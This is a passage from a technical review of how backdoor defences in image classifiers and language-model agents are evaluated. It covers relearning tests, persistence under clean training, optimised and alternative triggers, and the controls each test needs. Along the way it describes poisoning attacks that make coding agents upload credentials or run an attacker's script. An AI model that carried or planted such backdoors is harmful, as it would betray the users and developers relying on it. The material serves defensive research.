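The original attack may not return in that case, because training on clean pictures doesn't teach the network to link the detector to any particular class. But if the detector is inactive on all those pictures, its links to the new classes don't affect the loss, so ordinary gradient training leaves them at their random starting values unless a separate penalty shrinks them. The trigger could then push pictures towards an arbitrary class instead of the one the attacker chose. Nobody has tested this on FST's models, and the effect might be too small to matter.

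A disconnected feature does not seem to be a backdoor in the system as deployed, but it may be a risk in the weights. If the intervention test shows no effect, a company that runs the model on its own servers, with the limits in place and the weights fixed, can discount the detector's result. That result still matters if the company publishes the repaired weights, because other people may remove the limits, replace the final layer or train the model further.

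### What to run and report

An evaluator using this criterion needs the trigger, the backdoored model, the defended model and several reference models that were never poisoned, trained with different random seeds. At least one reference model should share the backdoored model's seed and training schedule. As in the strength sweep, the evaluator uses one set of inputs for selection (here, of neurons) and another for all measurements.

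The evaluator first measures the TAC of the selected neurons in all the models. Because neurons can have different roles in different networks, the evaluator should also select the most affected neurons separately in each reference and record how strongly they respond. The spread among the references shows how much response to expect without a backdoor. The evaluator can then calculate the BEC on the triggered inputs, using the same inputs without the trigger as a control, and run the intervention test on the defended model and the references.

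The report should give:

- the rule for selecting neurons, how many it selected in each layer, and whether the tester measured activations before or after any limits
- the average TAC in each layer for all models, with the range among the references
- the BEC for each layer as well as the average, with the similarities behind it and the scores on inputs without the trigger
- the effect of the intervention on the target class's score and on the model's answers
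- the changes the defence made to the weights, and any part of it that works only while the model is running

For a language model, the evaluator can learn features from the difference between the backdoored model and a reference model, then measure those features in the defended model without retraining them. The evaluator should report how often the strongest trigger-related features still respond and whether switching them off changes the output. If they respond but switching them off has no effect, the evaluator should report a remaining trace with no measured influence on the output.

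## The view that the backdoor must be hard to relearn

Developers often train a released model further before they use it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor built by training Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, through several more stages. On this view, if a backdoor returns after slight retraining, the repair only hid it. An evaluator should therefore retrain the defended model a little and check whether the attack comes back.

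Later training can affect a backdoor in different ways. In relearning, a suppressed attack returns when the new data includes a few poisoned examples. In emergence, an attack that had rarely or never worked before starts working under entirely clean training. In persistence, a working attack survives clean training. The criterion concerns relearning, but a developer whose own data is clean still has to worry about emergence and persistence.

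### The relearning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, planted four backdoors in image classifiers. The triggers were a corner patch, an overlay of random noise, a faint pattern that differs for each picture, and the trigger of a label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. They applied five defences, then retrained each defended model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for five epochs (passes through the data).

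Nearly all of these pictures were clean, to keep the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The retraining set contained five poisoned pictures for the patch attack, one for the overlay, ten for the varying pattern and two for the label-consistent attack.

The test had two controls. The first was a never-poisoned model, retrained on the same mixture. The second was exact purification, in which the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to a tenth of the clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the backdoored model on the result. A real defender could rarely do this, but it produces a model that starts from the backdoored one and has been trained directly against the trigger.

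The table gives averages over the four attacks for ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of the original training data poisoned. The BTI-DBF defence reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore the reconstruction.

| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned reference | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.34% | 2.22% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
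| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

On average, all five defences pass a 5% threshold for attack success rate before retraining but miss it by a wide margin afterwards. Across the main experiments, the average attack success rate after retraining returned to about 82% for models repaired by adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% for those repaired by FST.

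A backdoor can have a low ASR even when its trigger is strengthened, as in the strength sweep, and still be easy to relearn. Min and colleagues planted the overlay at 10% opacity and tested it at 20%, where it worked on at most 5.8% of pictures after any of the five defences. Retraining with a single poisoned picture then raised the ASR to between 55% and 100%.

Relearning tests may also rank defences differently from the backdoor existence coefficient. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, I-BAU and FT-SAM left relatively low coefficients and FST left a high one, but in these relearning experiments I-BAU's models regained the most attack success. This is only a hint, because the experiments used different settings.

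There are exceptions. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, I-BAU's models reached an ASR of only 17.9% on the patch, although the reference reached 4.1%. When the attackers poisoned 1% of the data instead of 5%, the pruned model's ASR for the overlay rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, while the reference's rose from 0.9% to 2.8%. A relearning result therefore applies to a particular defence, attack and network.

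### What exact purification shows

The models that relearned the backdoor quickly began as copies of the backdoored ones. This can inflate the backdoor existence coefficient, but it doesn't seem to explain the fast relearning, because the models repaired by exact purification also began as copies and didn't relearn the backdoor quickly.

Exactly purified models may not be equivalent to never-poisoned models, however. With one overlay picture in the retraining data, the reference's ASR rose to 8.1%, but the exactly purified model's rose only to 4.9%. Training on correctly labelled triggered pictures may teach a network to ignore the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to learn than for a model that has never seen the trigger. Resistance to relearning can therefore come from this added protection as well as from the absence of the old backdoor.

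Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee a good repair. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned backdoored language models on general instructions that contained the trigger, paired with normal answers. The mean attack success rate was still about 29% for both models they tested, compared with 65% and 69% after ordinary clean fine-tuning.

The mean combines very different results. Fine-tuning with the trigger reduced the ASR to 1% or less for backdoors that produced an insult or a refusal, but a backdoor that inserted a secret key into computer code still worked on 84% to 92% of prompts. The code backdoor responds to programming requests, and the general instructions used for the repair probably included too few of them. Kim and colleagues measured the ASR straight after the repair, without a relearning test, so even the successful repairs might not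 have lasted.

### Moving between two sets of weights

To explain why most defended models relearned so quickly, Min and colleagues built networks whose weights lie between those of the backdoored and defended models:

weights(t) = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × defended weights

The interpolated model is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the defended model at t = 1. A weight that is 2.0 in the backdoored model and 1.0 in the defended model is 1.6 at t = 0.4. The tester interpolates every weight this way, measures the resulting network's attack success rate on triggered pictures, and repeats the process for other values of t.

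For most defences, the ASR exceeded 20% at some points where t was below 0.5. For exact purification, it stayed at or below 2% at those points and rose only when t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored model. Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so the intermediate networks still worked.

Min and colleagues argue that ordinary defences stop as soon as the attack fails, which leaves the weights close to a region where the attack works. Training on a few poisoned examples is then enough to move them back into that region. Exact purification moves the weights further from it.

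The comparison has a weakness, because t measures a fraction of the distance between two models, and that distance differs between defences. Moving halfway back may change the weights of a lightly fine-tuned model less than those of a heavily altered one. Retraining also need not follow the straight line between the two models. The account would be better supported if a defence designed to move the weights along this line, away from the backdoored model, also made relearning harder.

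### Path-aware minimisation

Min and colleagues designed such a defence, path-aware minimisation. It begins with the backdoored model, a small clean set and triggered pictures reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. At each step, it temporarily moves the current weights a short way towards the backdoored model:

shifted weights = current weights + ρ × (backdoored − current) ÷ |backdoored − current|

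The vertical bars denote the length of the difference, so ρ sets the size of the move. The defence computes the weight change that would reduce the shifted network's errors, then applies that change to the current weights. Once the current network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger, ordinary training has little left to correct. The shifted network is closer to the backdoored one and still makes mistakes, so training continues to move the weights away from the backdoored network.

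In the ResNet-18 tests above, the ASR averaged 2.24% after path-aware minimisation and 4.55% after retraining. When BTI-DBF was combined with FT-SAM's training method instead, the patch attack's ASR returned to 100%. This contrast supports the idea that the direction back towards the backdoored model matters.

The size of the move matters too, as these results for the overlay show:

| ρ | Clean accuracy after defence | ASR after defence | ASR after retraining |
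|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

Models with ρ at 0.3 and 0.5 would score almost the same on an ordinary ASR test. Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.9 for the patch and label-consistent attacks and 0.5 for the other two, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. They suggest raising ρ for as long as clean accuracy stays above a set level.

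The results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The average ASR after retraining was 7.48%, compared with about 1.4% for the reference, although the paper's text gives less than 4.5% for every dataset. ASR reached 14.26% for the pattern that varies from picture to picture. Clean accuracy also fell by nearly five points.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* reports reactivation tests on a vision transformer, a different type of image network. Path-aware minimisation prevented reactivation for the patch, the warping attack and a trigger that depends on the input, but not for a reflection, a wave pattern or a clean-label attack called Narcissus. Pruning and SAU failed more generally. The paper's own method did best, with an average ASR of 12.48% after reactivation.

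### Clean training can reveal a backdoor

The evidence on emergence comes from language models that nobody had tried to repair. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on web text that was 0.1% poisoned. The poisoned documents presented a link between a trigger and a harmful command as fact. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. An attack counted as successful if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's script.

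The test used about 1,000 prompts, with 32 answers drawn for each. The single-attempt score is the share of all answers that contain the harmful command. The 32-attempt score is the share of prompts for which at least one answer contains it. The table gives both scores for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", and the other was a rare string of symbols.

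| Stage | File path, 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| After preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Never-poisoned models did not issue the harmful command at any stage. Hu and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model had to learn the format in which an agent receives and answers requests before the attack could emerge. Before instruction tuning, it could hardly perform even ordinary command-line tasks in that format, so a low ASR was weak evidence of what it had learned.

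Before instruction tuning, the file-path trigger already worked on 85.0% of prompts over 32 attempts in one training run, but on only 1.3% in another. Emergence is clearer in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 2.9% to 55.9%.

Whether a backdoor counts as removed can also depend on the choice of score. After instruction tuning, the rare string succeeds on 2.2% of single attempts, which is below a 5% threshold, but it succeeds at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, which is above it. If each attempt had the same 2.2% chance of success on every prompt, about 51% of prompts would succeed at least once, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts and training runs.

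Before instruction tuning, a defended model could have an attack success rate close to zero for the same reason an undefended one does. To find out whether the defence worked, an evaluator has to finish the ordinary training and then compare the model with an undefended one that has gone through the same stages.

### Persistence under clean training

Zhan and colleagues studied a backdoor in which a comment in the code made a programming agent upload a file of credentials. They trained three models with this backdoor on clean examples of successful programming work, as a developer would. The ASR fell from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. Reinforcement learning on further tasks left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

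Zhan and colleagues also tried placing the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, and the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise could be due to chance, and the researchers say the result still needs to be reproduced.

More of the same clean training had little effect on the middle model. Another 3,100 updates on the original 5,000 examples lowered its ASR from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. But 3,100 updates on new examples lowered it from 17% to 2%. A stalled ASR may therefore mean that the model has little more to learn from that dataset. The new examples were also of a different kind, taken from failed attempts at tasks, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop.

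With 100 test cases, the 95% confidence interval around an attack success rate of 2% runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Nobody retrained this model on poisoned examples, so the result can't show whether the backdoor had become hard to relearn.

Persistence also depends on how the attacker prepared the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues first trained the backdoor to withstand later fine-tuning, the middle model's attack success rate was still 74% after the same clean training.

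### How much a head start matters

The relearning test hands the attacker write access, the ability to change the model's weights or add to its training data. Someone with that access can plant a new backdoor whether or not an old one survives. Like a disconnected trigger detector, a failed relearning test matters little to a company that keeps its weights fixed. (Min and colleagues also propose a way to revive the attack by altering only the inputs.)

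An attacker could more plausibly insert a few poisoned examples when a developer fine-tunes a model on web text or customer data. Even then, the surviving backdoor may save the attacker little work. Min and colleagues limited the patch test to five poisoned pictures because ten would have significantly raised the attack success rate of a clean model as well. An attacker who can insert five pictures can probably insert ten. For this trigger, fast relearning seems to be better evidence of what remains in the weights than of extra danger.

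Any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples, so the ASR after retraining means little by itself. A better measure is how many poisoned examples each model needs to reach a given ASR. If the defended model reaches 50% after four examples and the never-poisoned reference needs 16, the defended model has a clear head start. If both need 16, the test has found no head start, even though both models end up with a backdoor.

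*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports such a curve for a model that answers questions about pictures, using 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with only 50 examples, while the ASR of models repaired by the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, rose much more slowly. The paper concludes that attackers must rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. But it compares only defended models and the undefended one, so it doesn't show how quickly a never-poisoned model would learn the same attack.

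Comparison with the reference can also mislead if the defence changes how easily a network learns. Pruning, for example, might make a network learn any new pattern faster or slower. A defence that prevented all further learning would pass the relearning test, but developers could not adapt the model to new tasks. The evaluator should therefore also apply the defence to a never-poisoned model and measure how quickly each model learns an unrelated new trigger.

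### What to run and report

An evaluator using this criterion should fix the retraining recipe before seeing any results from the defended model. The recipe specifies the number of clean examples, the learning rate, the number of epochs and a series of increasing numbers of poisoned examples to test. The series should start at zero, because if the attack returns after training on clean examples alone, the model did not relearn it from poisoned ones. It should end at the number at which the never-poisoned reference model reliably learns the backdoor.

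The evaluator retrains the defended model, the reference, the reference after the same defence and, if possible, a model repaired by exact purification. For each number of poisoned examples, the evaluator needs to try several random selections, because a single picture may change the result. The defended model passes if it needs at least about as many poisoned examples as the references to learn the backdoor.

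The report should give:

- the retraining recipe, the poison counts and the reasons for choosing them
- the ASR and clean accuracy of every model at each count, with the range over selections and training runs
- the number of poisoned examples that each model needs to reach an ASR fixed in advance, such as 50%, for the original trigger and for an unrelated new one
- the ASR after each stage of any clean training that the developer plans, with the amount of data and whether the model had seen it before
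- for language models, the ASR for single and repeated attempts

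## Whether a revived attack proves the old backdoor survived

The relearning test changes a defended model's weights. Researchers have also revived attacks by changing only the input. They search for small alterations to it that make the attack work on a particular model, which produces an optimised trigger. These searches often raise the attack success rate (ASR) from close to zero to above 90%.

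Zhu and colleagues conclude that the old backdoor was dormant and that the optimised trigger reactivated it. But searching for such a trigger can fool almost any image classifier. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes (adversarial perturbations) make even unpoisoned networks misclassify pictures, and whoever runs the search can choose which wrong class the model outputs. If the search can make a clean model classify a frog as an aeroplane, its success on a defended model doesn't show that any of the backdoor is left.

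The earlier frog example shows how to tell the two explanations apart. "Frog" leads "aeroplane" by 4 points. In the defended model, the original trigger still cuts that lead by 3 points, so the search only has to find a change worth slightly more than 1 point to make the model predict "aeroplane". In a reference model that was never poisoned, the trigger has no effect, so the search has to find a change worth more than 4 points.

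| Points the search can add | Defended model | Never-poisoned reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| 2 | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
| 5 | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |

Only the middle row shows the remaining effect. A search allowed to change the picture a lot will succeed on both models, and one allowed to change it very little will fail on both. A revived attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the search budget (how much change and effort is allowed) and whether the same search succeeds on a clean model.

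### Seven attacks and six defences

Zhu and colleagues tested seven attacks and six defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. They looked for a single change that would work on all pictures with the trigger, altering each pixel value by at most 5% of the full range. They ran one version of the test with full access to the model and another in which they could only submit pictures and see the scores, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives the average ASR over the seven attacks, with the never-poisoned control in the last row.

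| Model | Original trigger | Optimised, full access | Optimised, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| Neural attention distillation | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| Never-poisoned | – | 85.00% | 56.98% |

Full access raised the average ASR over all six defences by 76.94 points, from 16.98% to 93.92%. The same kind of search reached 85.00% on clean models (last row), only 8.92 points lower, so the increase is not strong evidence of dormant backdoors.

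When the attacker could only query the model, the excess over the success rate on never-poisoned models was 2.95 points. The attack's success rate was well above that clean rate on models repaired by FT-SAM, but almost 14 points below it on models repaired by SAU.

The query search was also unreliable. After neural attention distillation, the original smooth low-frequency trigger still worked on 75.47% of pictures, but the trigger found by the search worked on only 17.01%. A failed query search is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, because the search may have missed a trigger that still works.

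### How large the excess is

Zhu and colleagues ran the control in four setups. GTSRB is a set of photographs of German traffic signs, and VGG-19 is an older image network.

| Setup | Clean, full access | Defended, full access | Excess | Clean, queries | Defended, queries | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 | 56.98% | 59.93% | 2.95 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 | 14.02% | 40.81% | 26.79 |
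| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 | 50.87% | 61.81% | 10.94 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 | 43.60% | 51.04% | 7.44 |
| Average | 61.72% | 79.31% | 17.59 | 41.37% | 53.40% | 12.03 |

The defended models were easier to attack than the clean ones in all four setups, which supports the claim that the two differ. But the search averaged 61.72% on clean models, more than three quarters of its 79.31% average on defended models, so it could achieve most of that success without a backdoor.

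Even the excess on CIFAR-10 comes partly from models that the defences had not repaired. The 93.92% average covers all 42 combinations of attack and defence, including the four in which Neural Cleanse left the backdoor fully working. Those four fall outside the dispute, which concerns only models that pass a success-rate test.

In 27 of the 42 combinations, the ASR on the original trigger was below 5%. Their average ASR after the full-access search was 91.1%, which reduces the excess over clean models to 6.1 points. After the query search, their average ASR was 54.5%, about 2.5 points below the clean rate. The CIFAR-10 results therefore provide little evidence that a low-ASR model is easier to attack through queries than a clean one.

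The full-access figures may understate the difference, however, because the attack already succeeds on 85% of pictures in clean models, and the rate in defended models can be at most 15 points higher. The gap looks larger when measured by failures, since the attack failed on 15% of pictures in clean models and 6% in defended ones. The excess is also much larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack succeeded on fewer than 40% of pictures in the clean model, leaving more room for a difference.

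On CIFAR-10 too, a smaller limit on how much the search can change an image would leave more room for a defended model's success rate to differ from a clean model's. Zhu and colleagues varied this limit on defended models and found that high success rates were hard to reach with small changes, while large changes brought every model close to 100%. The most informative comparison would use a limit at which the search rarely succeeds on a clean model, as in the middle row of the frog example.

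A real excess could still have causes other than the old backdoor. Fine-tuning or pruning on a small set of images may make a network easier to fool in general, whether or not it was ever poisoned. To rule this out, a tester has to apply the same defence to a never-poisoned model and attack that too. Other defences make a network harder to fool in general. SAU trains for this kind of robustness, so its low query result could reflect that as much as thorough removal of the backdoor.

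### Attacks that carry over between models

In another test by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker had no access to the target model. They searched for changes that worked on three defended models and applied them to models repaired by the other three methods. The average ASR was 80.55% for SAU's models and 70.33% for FST's. (The figures printed for FT-SAM are identical, for all seven attacks, to I-BAU's full-access figures in another table, so they are probably a copying error.)

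This might happen because the defended models share remnants of one backdoor. It might also happen because they inherited the same ordinary features from the backdoored network, and adversarial perturbations often transfer even between networks trained separately. Testing the same perturbations on a model that was never poisoned would show how much of the attack's success depends on the backdoor.

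The results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, are also open to interpretation. The full-access search raised the average ASR from 56.84% to 92.08% after ordinary fine-tuning, and from 26.84% to 80.46% after CleanCLIP, a defence designed for this kind of model. In both cases, the original trigger still worked on many pictures before the search, and the published control covers only the classifiers.

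In their NeurIPS 2024 slides, Zhu and colleagues address the mechanism more directly by comparing the original attack, the revived attack and a general adversarial perturbation that doesn't start from the trigger. They report that the original and revived attacks activate the network in very similar ways, while the general perturbation works differently. Starting from the trigger also made the search for an attack easier and faster, and the original and revived triggers withstood random noise better than the general perturbation did.

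These are the right comparisons, but their results also have a simpler explanation. A revived trigger is the original trigger plus a small change, so the two images look almost the same and should produce similar activations even in a clean network. A visible patch or overlay is also a much larger change than the perturbation alone, so noise should disturb it less. The faster search is harder to explain without a surviving backdoor, but it needs a control that starts the search from the same trigger on a never-poisoned model. Riaz and Yu's comparison of search lengths lacked the same control.

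### A search that spares clean models

Min and colleagues tried to build an attack that would revive the backdoor without fooling clean models. They began with a defended model and a copy of it that had relearned the backdoor from a few poisoned pictures. They then trained a small separate network, the generator, to change each picture slightly so that the defended model would respond to the changed picture as the relearned copy responded to the original.

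Across five defences and four attacks on CIFAR-10, the ASR on triggered pictures rose by an average of 66.13 points. The changes had little effect on pictures without the trigger, or on clean models whether or not the trigger was present. Min and colleagues therefore argue that the generator recovered the changes needed to reactivate the backdoor, rather than merely finding ordinary adversarial perturbations.

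However, the simplest version of their method also fooled clean models. They added a penalty for success on an exactly purified model, which served as a stand-in for a clean one. In simplified form, the generator minimises

mismatch with the relearned copy + α × errors on the exactly purified model

where α sets the weight of the penalty. They chose α partly to reduce the attack's success on clean models, so a low rate on those models is to some extent a product of the design.

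Training also taught the generator to leave the model's answers unchanged on pictures without the trigger, because half of its training pictures were ordinary ones, on which the relearned copy still gives normal answers. Since the generator receives the whole picture, it could learn to recognise the trigger and make a harmful change only when the trigger is present. The attack would then depend on the trigger even if the defended model no longer responded to it.

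The result still shows that the defended models have weaknesses that the exactly purified model lacks. If both kinds of model had exactly the same weaknesses, the penalty would have suppressed the attack on both, but the attack stayed strong on the defended models. The difference also held in the final test, which used clean models that the generator had not trained against.

But any two networks have somewhat different weaknesses, and a search that rewards success on one and penalises it on the other may exploit that difference. The missing control would run the same search on two never-poisoned models, with one as the target and the other as the protected stand-in. If the generator could separate those two equally well, its selectivity would not be evidence of a backdoor.

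Min and colleagues call this a query-based attack because the attacker doesn't alter the deployed model. But preparing it ordinarily requires the model's weights, because the relearned copy is made by retraining the defended model. When they applied changes made for one defence to models repaired by the others, the average ASR was 32.1%, much lower than the success rates for a known defence. This average is a better guide to the danger from an attacker who doesn't know the defence.

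### Alternative triggers

The searches described so far mostly start from a picture with the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary pictures and looks for *alternative triggers*, patterns that differ from the original but are meant to activate the same backdoor. If these exist, training a model to ignore the original trigger may leave other ways to set off the attack.

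According to the abstract, the paper proves that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers. The body contains a definition, an assumption and an interpretation, but no formal theorem. The paper defines a trigger as a small change to the input that nearly always produces the target class. It assumes that, under most small random changes, a triggered picture keeps its target label and an ordinary picture keeps its correct label.

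Abad and colleagues say the assumption covers most but not all small changes, so the trigger can be an exception, a small change that does alter the answer. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and in a space with so many dimensions, nearly every random change can be harmless even if a few particular changes are not.

The assumption implies that a backdoor has many triggers, since the original plus almost any faint noise will also work, but these are all nearly the same pattern. Abad and colleagues argue that very different patterns can also activate the same backdoor. Their argument is based on the features, the 512 numbers that their networks calculate just before the class scores. The trigger shifts these features, on average, in a direction that raises the target class's score. Because the network condenses thousands of pixel values into 512 features, many different changes to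 a picture can shift the features in that direction.

That argument is plausible, but it also applies to clean networks. A classifier that was never poisoned has feature directions that raise the score for "aeroplane", and many pixel changes move its features in those directions. The argument makes it likely that many patterns lead to the target class, but it doesn't show that the poisoned training is the cause.

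The definition of the *backdoor region* has a similar weakness. The paper first defines it as part of the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class, and later as that whole region. When the target class is "aeroplane", the broader definition includes every picture classified as an aeroplane, even photographs of real aeroplanes. Every adversarial perturbation that makes the network classify a picture as an aeroplane would then count as an alternative trigger.

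### Searching along the backdoor's direction

Abad and colleagues find the direction by averaging each feature's trigger-activated change and scaling the list of averages to length 1. Suppose there are only two features, and the trigger raises them by 6 and 8 on average. The list (6, 8) has length 10, so the direction d is (0.6, 0.8). A change of (3, 4) moves the features 5 units along d. A change of (8, −6) is as large as the trigger's average change but doesn't move the features along d at all, since 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0.

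Their feature-guided attack looks for a change to each picture that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

β × (features · d) − loss for the target class

The dot means multiplying the features by d, number by number, and adding the results. The first term rewards movement along d, the second rewards the target answer, and β sets the balance between them. An ordinary targeted search uses only the second term.

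To check the direction d, the researchers moved the features of 100 pictures along it. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at six tenths of the trigger's full shift, and to nearly 100% at the full shift, so d leads to the target class in a backdoored model. But a direction from ordinary pictures towards real aeroplanes might do the same, even in a clean model, so the check doesn't show that d is specific to the backdoor.

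Guiding the search along d did not make the attack more successful. On backdoored ResNet-18 models, with a limit of 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the guided search scored between 92.36% and 100% for four attacks on CIFAR-10, while the ordinary search scored between 93.63% and 100%. Across all twelve combinations of four attacks and three datasets, the ordinary search did better in eleven and tied in one.

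The guidance is meant to identify the mechanism, so the paper compares how closely each search's results align with d. The guided results align more closely, but the ordinary results are fairly similar. Abad and colleagues infer that both searches converge on the backdoor region. But the paper measures alignment using features from the last layer before the class scores, where d strongly raises the target class's score. A change that makes the network classify an image as "aeroplane" has to raise that score relative to the others, so some alignment with d is likely even if the search has nothing to do with the backdoor.

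### After the defences

Abad and colleagues then ran the guided search on defended CIFAR-10 models. The BAN method fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons. An attack success rate near 10% on the original trigger means the trigger has no effect, because their never-poisoned models also score about 10%.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative trigger after BAN | Original trigger after attention distillation | Alternative trigger after attention distillation |
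|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Overlay | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warping | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-dependent | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

They also used the real trigger to repair models, in essentially the same way as exact purification. The original trigger's success rate then fell to about chance level for every attack except the input-dependent one, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

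This result casts some doubt on the claim that a revived attack reveals an old backdoor, because the exactly purified models of Min and colleagues relearned the backdoor about as slowly as clean models did. The guided search may detect a remnant that relearning misses. Or it may measure a weakness that networks have with or without a backdoor, in which case even a perfectly repaired model would fail the test.

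Another experiment fits the second explanation at least as well. Abad and colleagues trained backdoored models on correctly labeled pictures containing alternative triggers, then searched for such triggers again. For the patch, overlay and warping attacks on CIFAR-10, the new search still succeeded on 95% to 99% of pictures, even with changes limited to 8 on the pixel scale. They conclude that removing one alternative trigger leaves the wider backdoor region intact. But ordinary adversarial weaknesses are also hard to remove this way, because training a network to resist one set of perturbations leaves it vulnerable to many others.

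Abad and colleagues do not report running their search on never-poisoned models, which is the control needed to tell whether the revived attack depends on the old backdoor. They tested those models only with the original trigger, which had no effect, and took this as confirmation that the models have no backdoor region. But the search by Zhu and colleagues succeeded on 85% of pictures in clean CIFAR-10 models, using one change for all pictures and a limit of about 13 on the same pixel scale. The search by Abad and colleagues has an easier task because it can tailor the change to each picture and has a limit of 32. The networks and training differ, but we expect this search would also have high success rates on clean models.

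Alternative triggers also depend on the picture and the model, so they look more like ordinary adversarial perturbations than like the white square. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest evidence for a stable backdoor region would be a single pattern that worked across many pictures and models, and they leave the search for one to future work. Such a pattern would also need a clean control.

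### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would run the same search on defended models and on matched models that were never poisoned but went through the same defence. It would use the same pictures, limit on the change, and number of steps or queries for both groups.

The search should also start both from pictures with the original trigger and from the same pictures without it. Suppose a search with a small limit gives these invented results:

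| Model | Starting with the trigger | Starting without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Reference after the same defence | 18% | 15% | 3 points |

Even without the trigger, the defended model is 5 points easier to fool than the reference, which may be general fragility. But adding the trigger raises the search's success rate by 40 points in the defended model and by only 3 in the reference. This 37-point difference would be good evidence that the defended model is still sensitive to the old trigger. If the trigger helped equally in both models, the success rate would be no evidence of this, however high it was.

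The difference can disappear when the search is too weak or too strong, so testing at one limit is not enough. A better summary is the smallest change that makes the attack succeed on half the pictures, measured for each model and starting point over several training runs.

This experiment could still miss a backdoor that other triggers can activate without the original pattern. To detect one, researchers need to test the mechanism. They could find the trigger's direction in the backdoored model before the defence, remove movement along that direction from the defended model's activations, and check whether the optimised trigger still works. The test should include layers well before the class scores, because in the last layer almost any successful attack will move activations partly along the target class's direction.

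Removing a direction can stop an attack by making the network less likely to answer "aeroplane" for any image. The researchers should therefore check that the network still recognises real aeroplanes, and repeat the test with a direction calculated from ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. They should also run the test on a model repaired by exact purification and on a model that was never poisoned. They need to recalculate the trigger's direction for the never-poisoned model, because its features have different meanings.

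If removing the trigger's direction stops the revived attack in the defended model but has little effect on equally successful attacks in the controls, the revived attack probably still uses the old mechanism. If removing it makes no difference in any of the models, the revived attack produces the same output through a different mechanism. In that case, the defended model could be easier to attack than a clean one because the repair weakened it, even though the original backdoor is gone.

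## What tests on a known trigger show about unknown ones

Nearly every test described so far starts from the original trigger. A company that downloads a model usually doesn't have it, and doesn't know whether the model contains one backdoor, several or none. A model can ignore a white square in every picture and still classify a frog as an aeroplane when the picture has a thin blue border, so an ASR of zero for the square supports a claim only about the square. (The alternative triggers in the previous section are a separate problem, since they are supposed to set off the same backdoor.)

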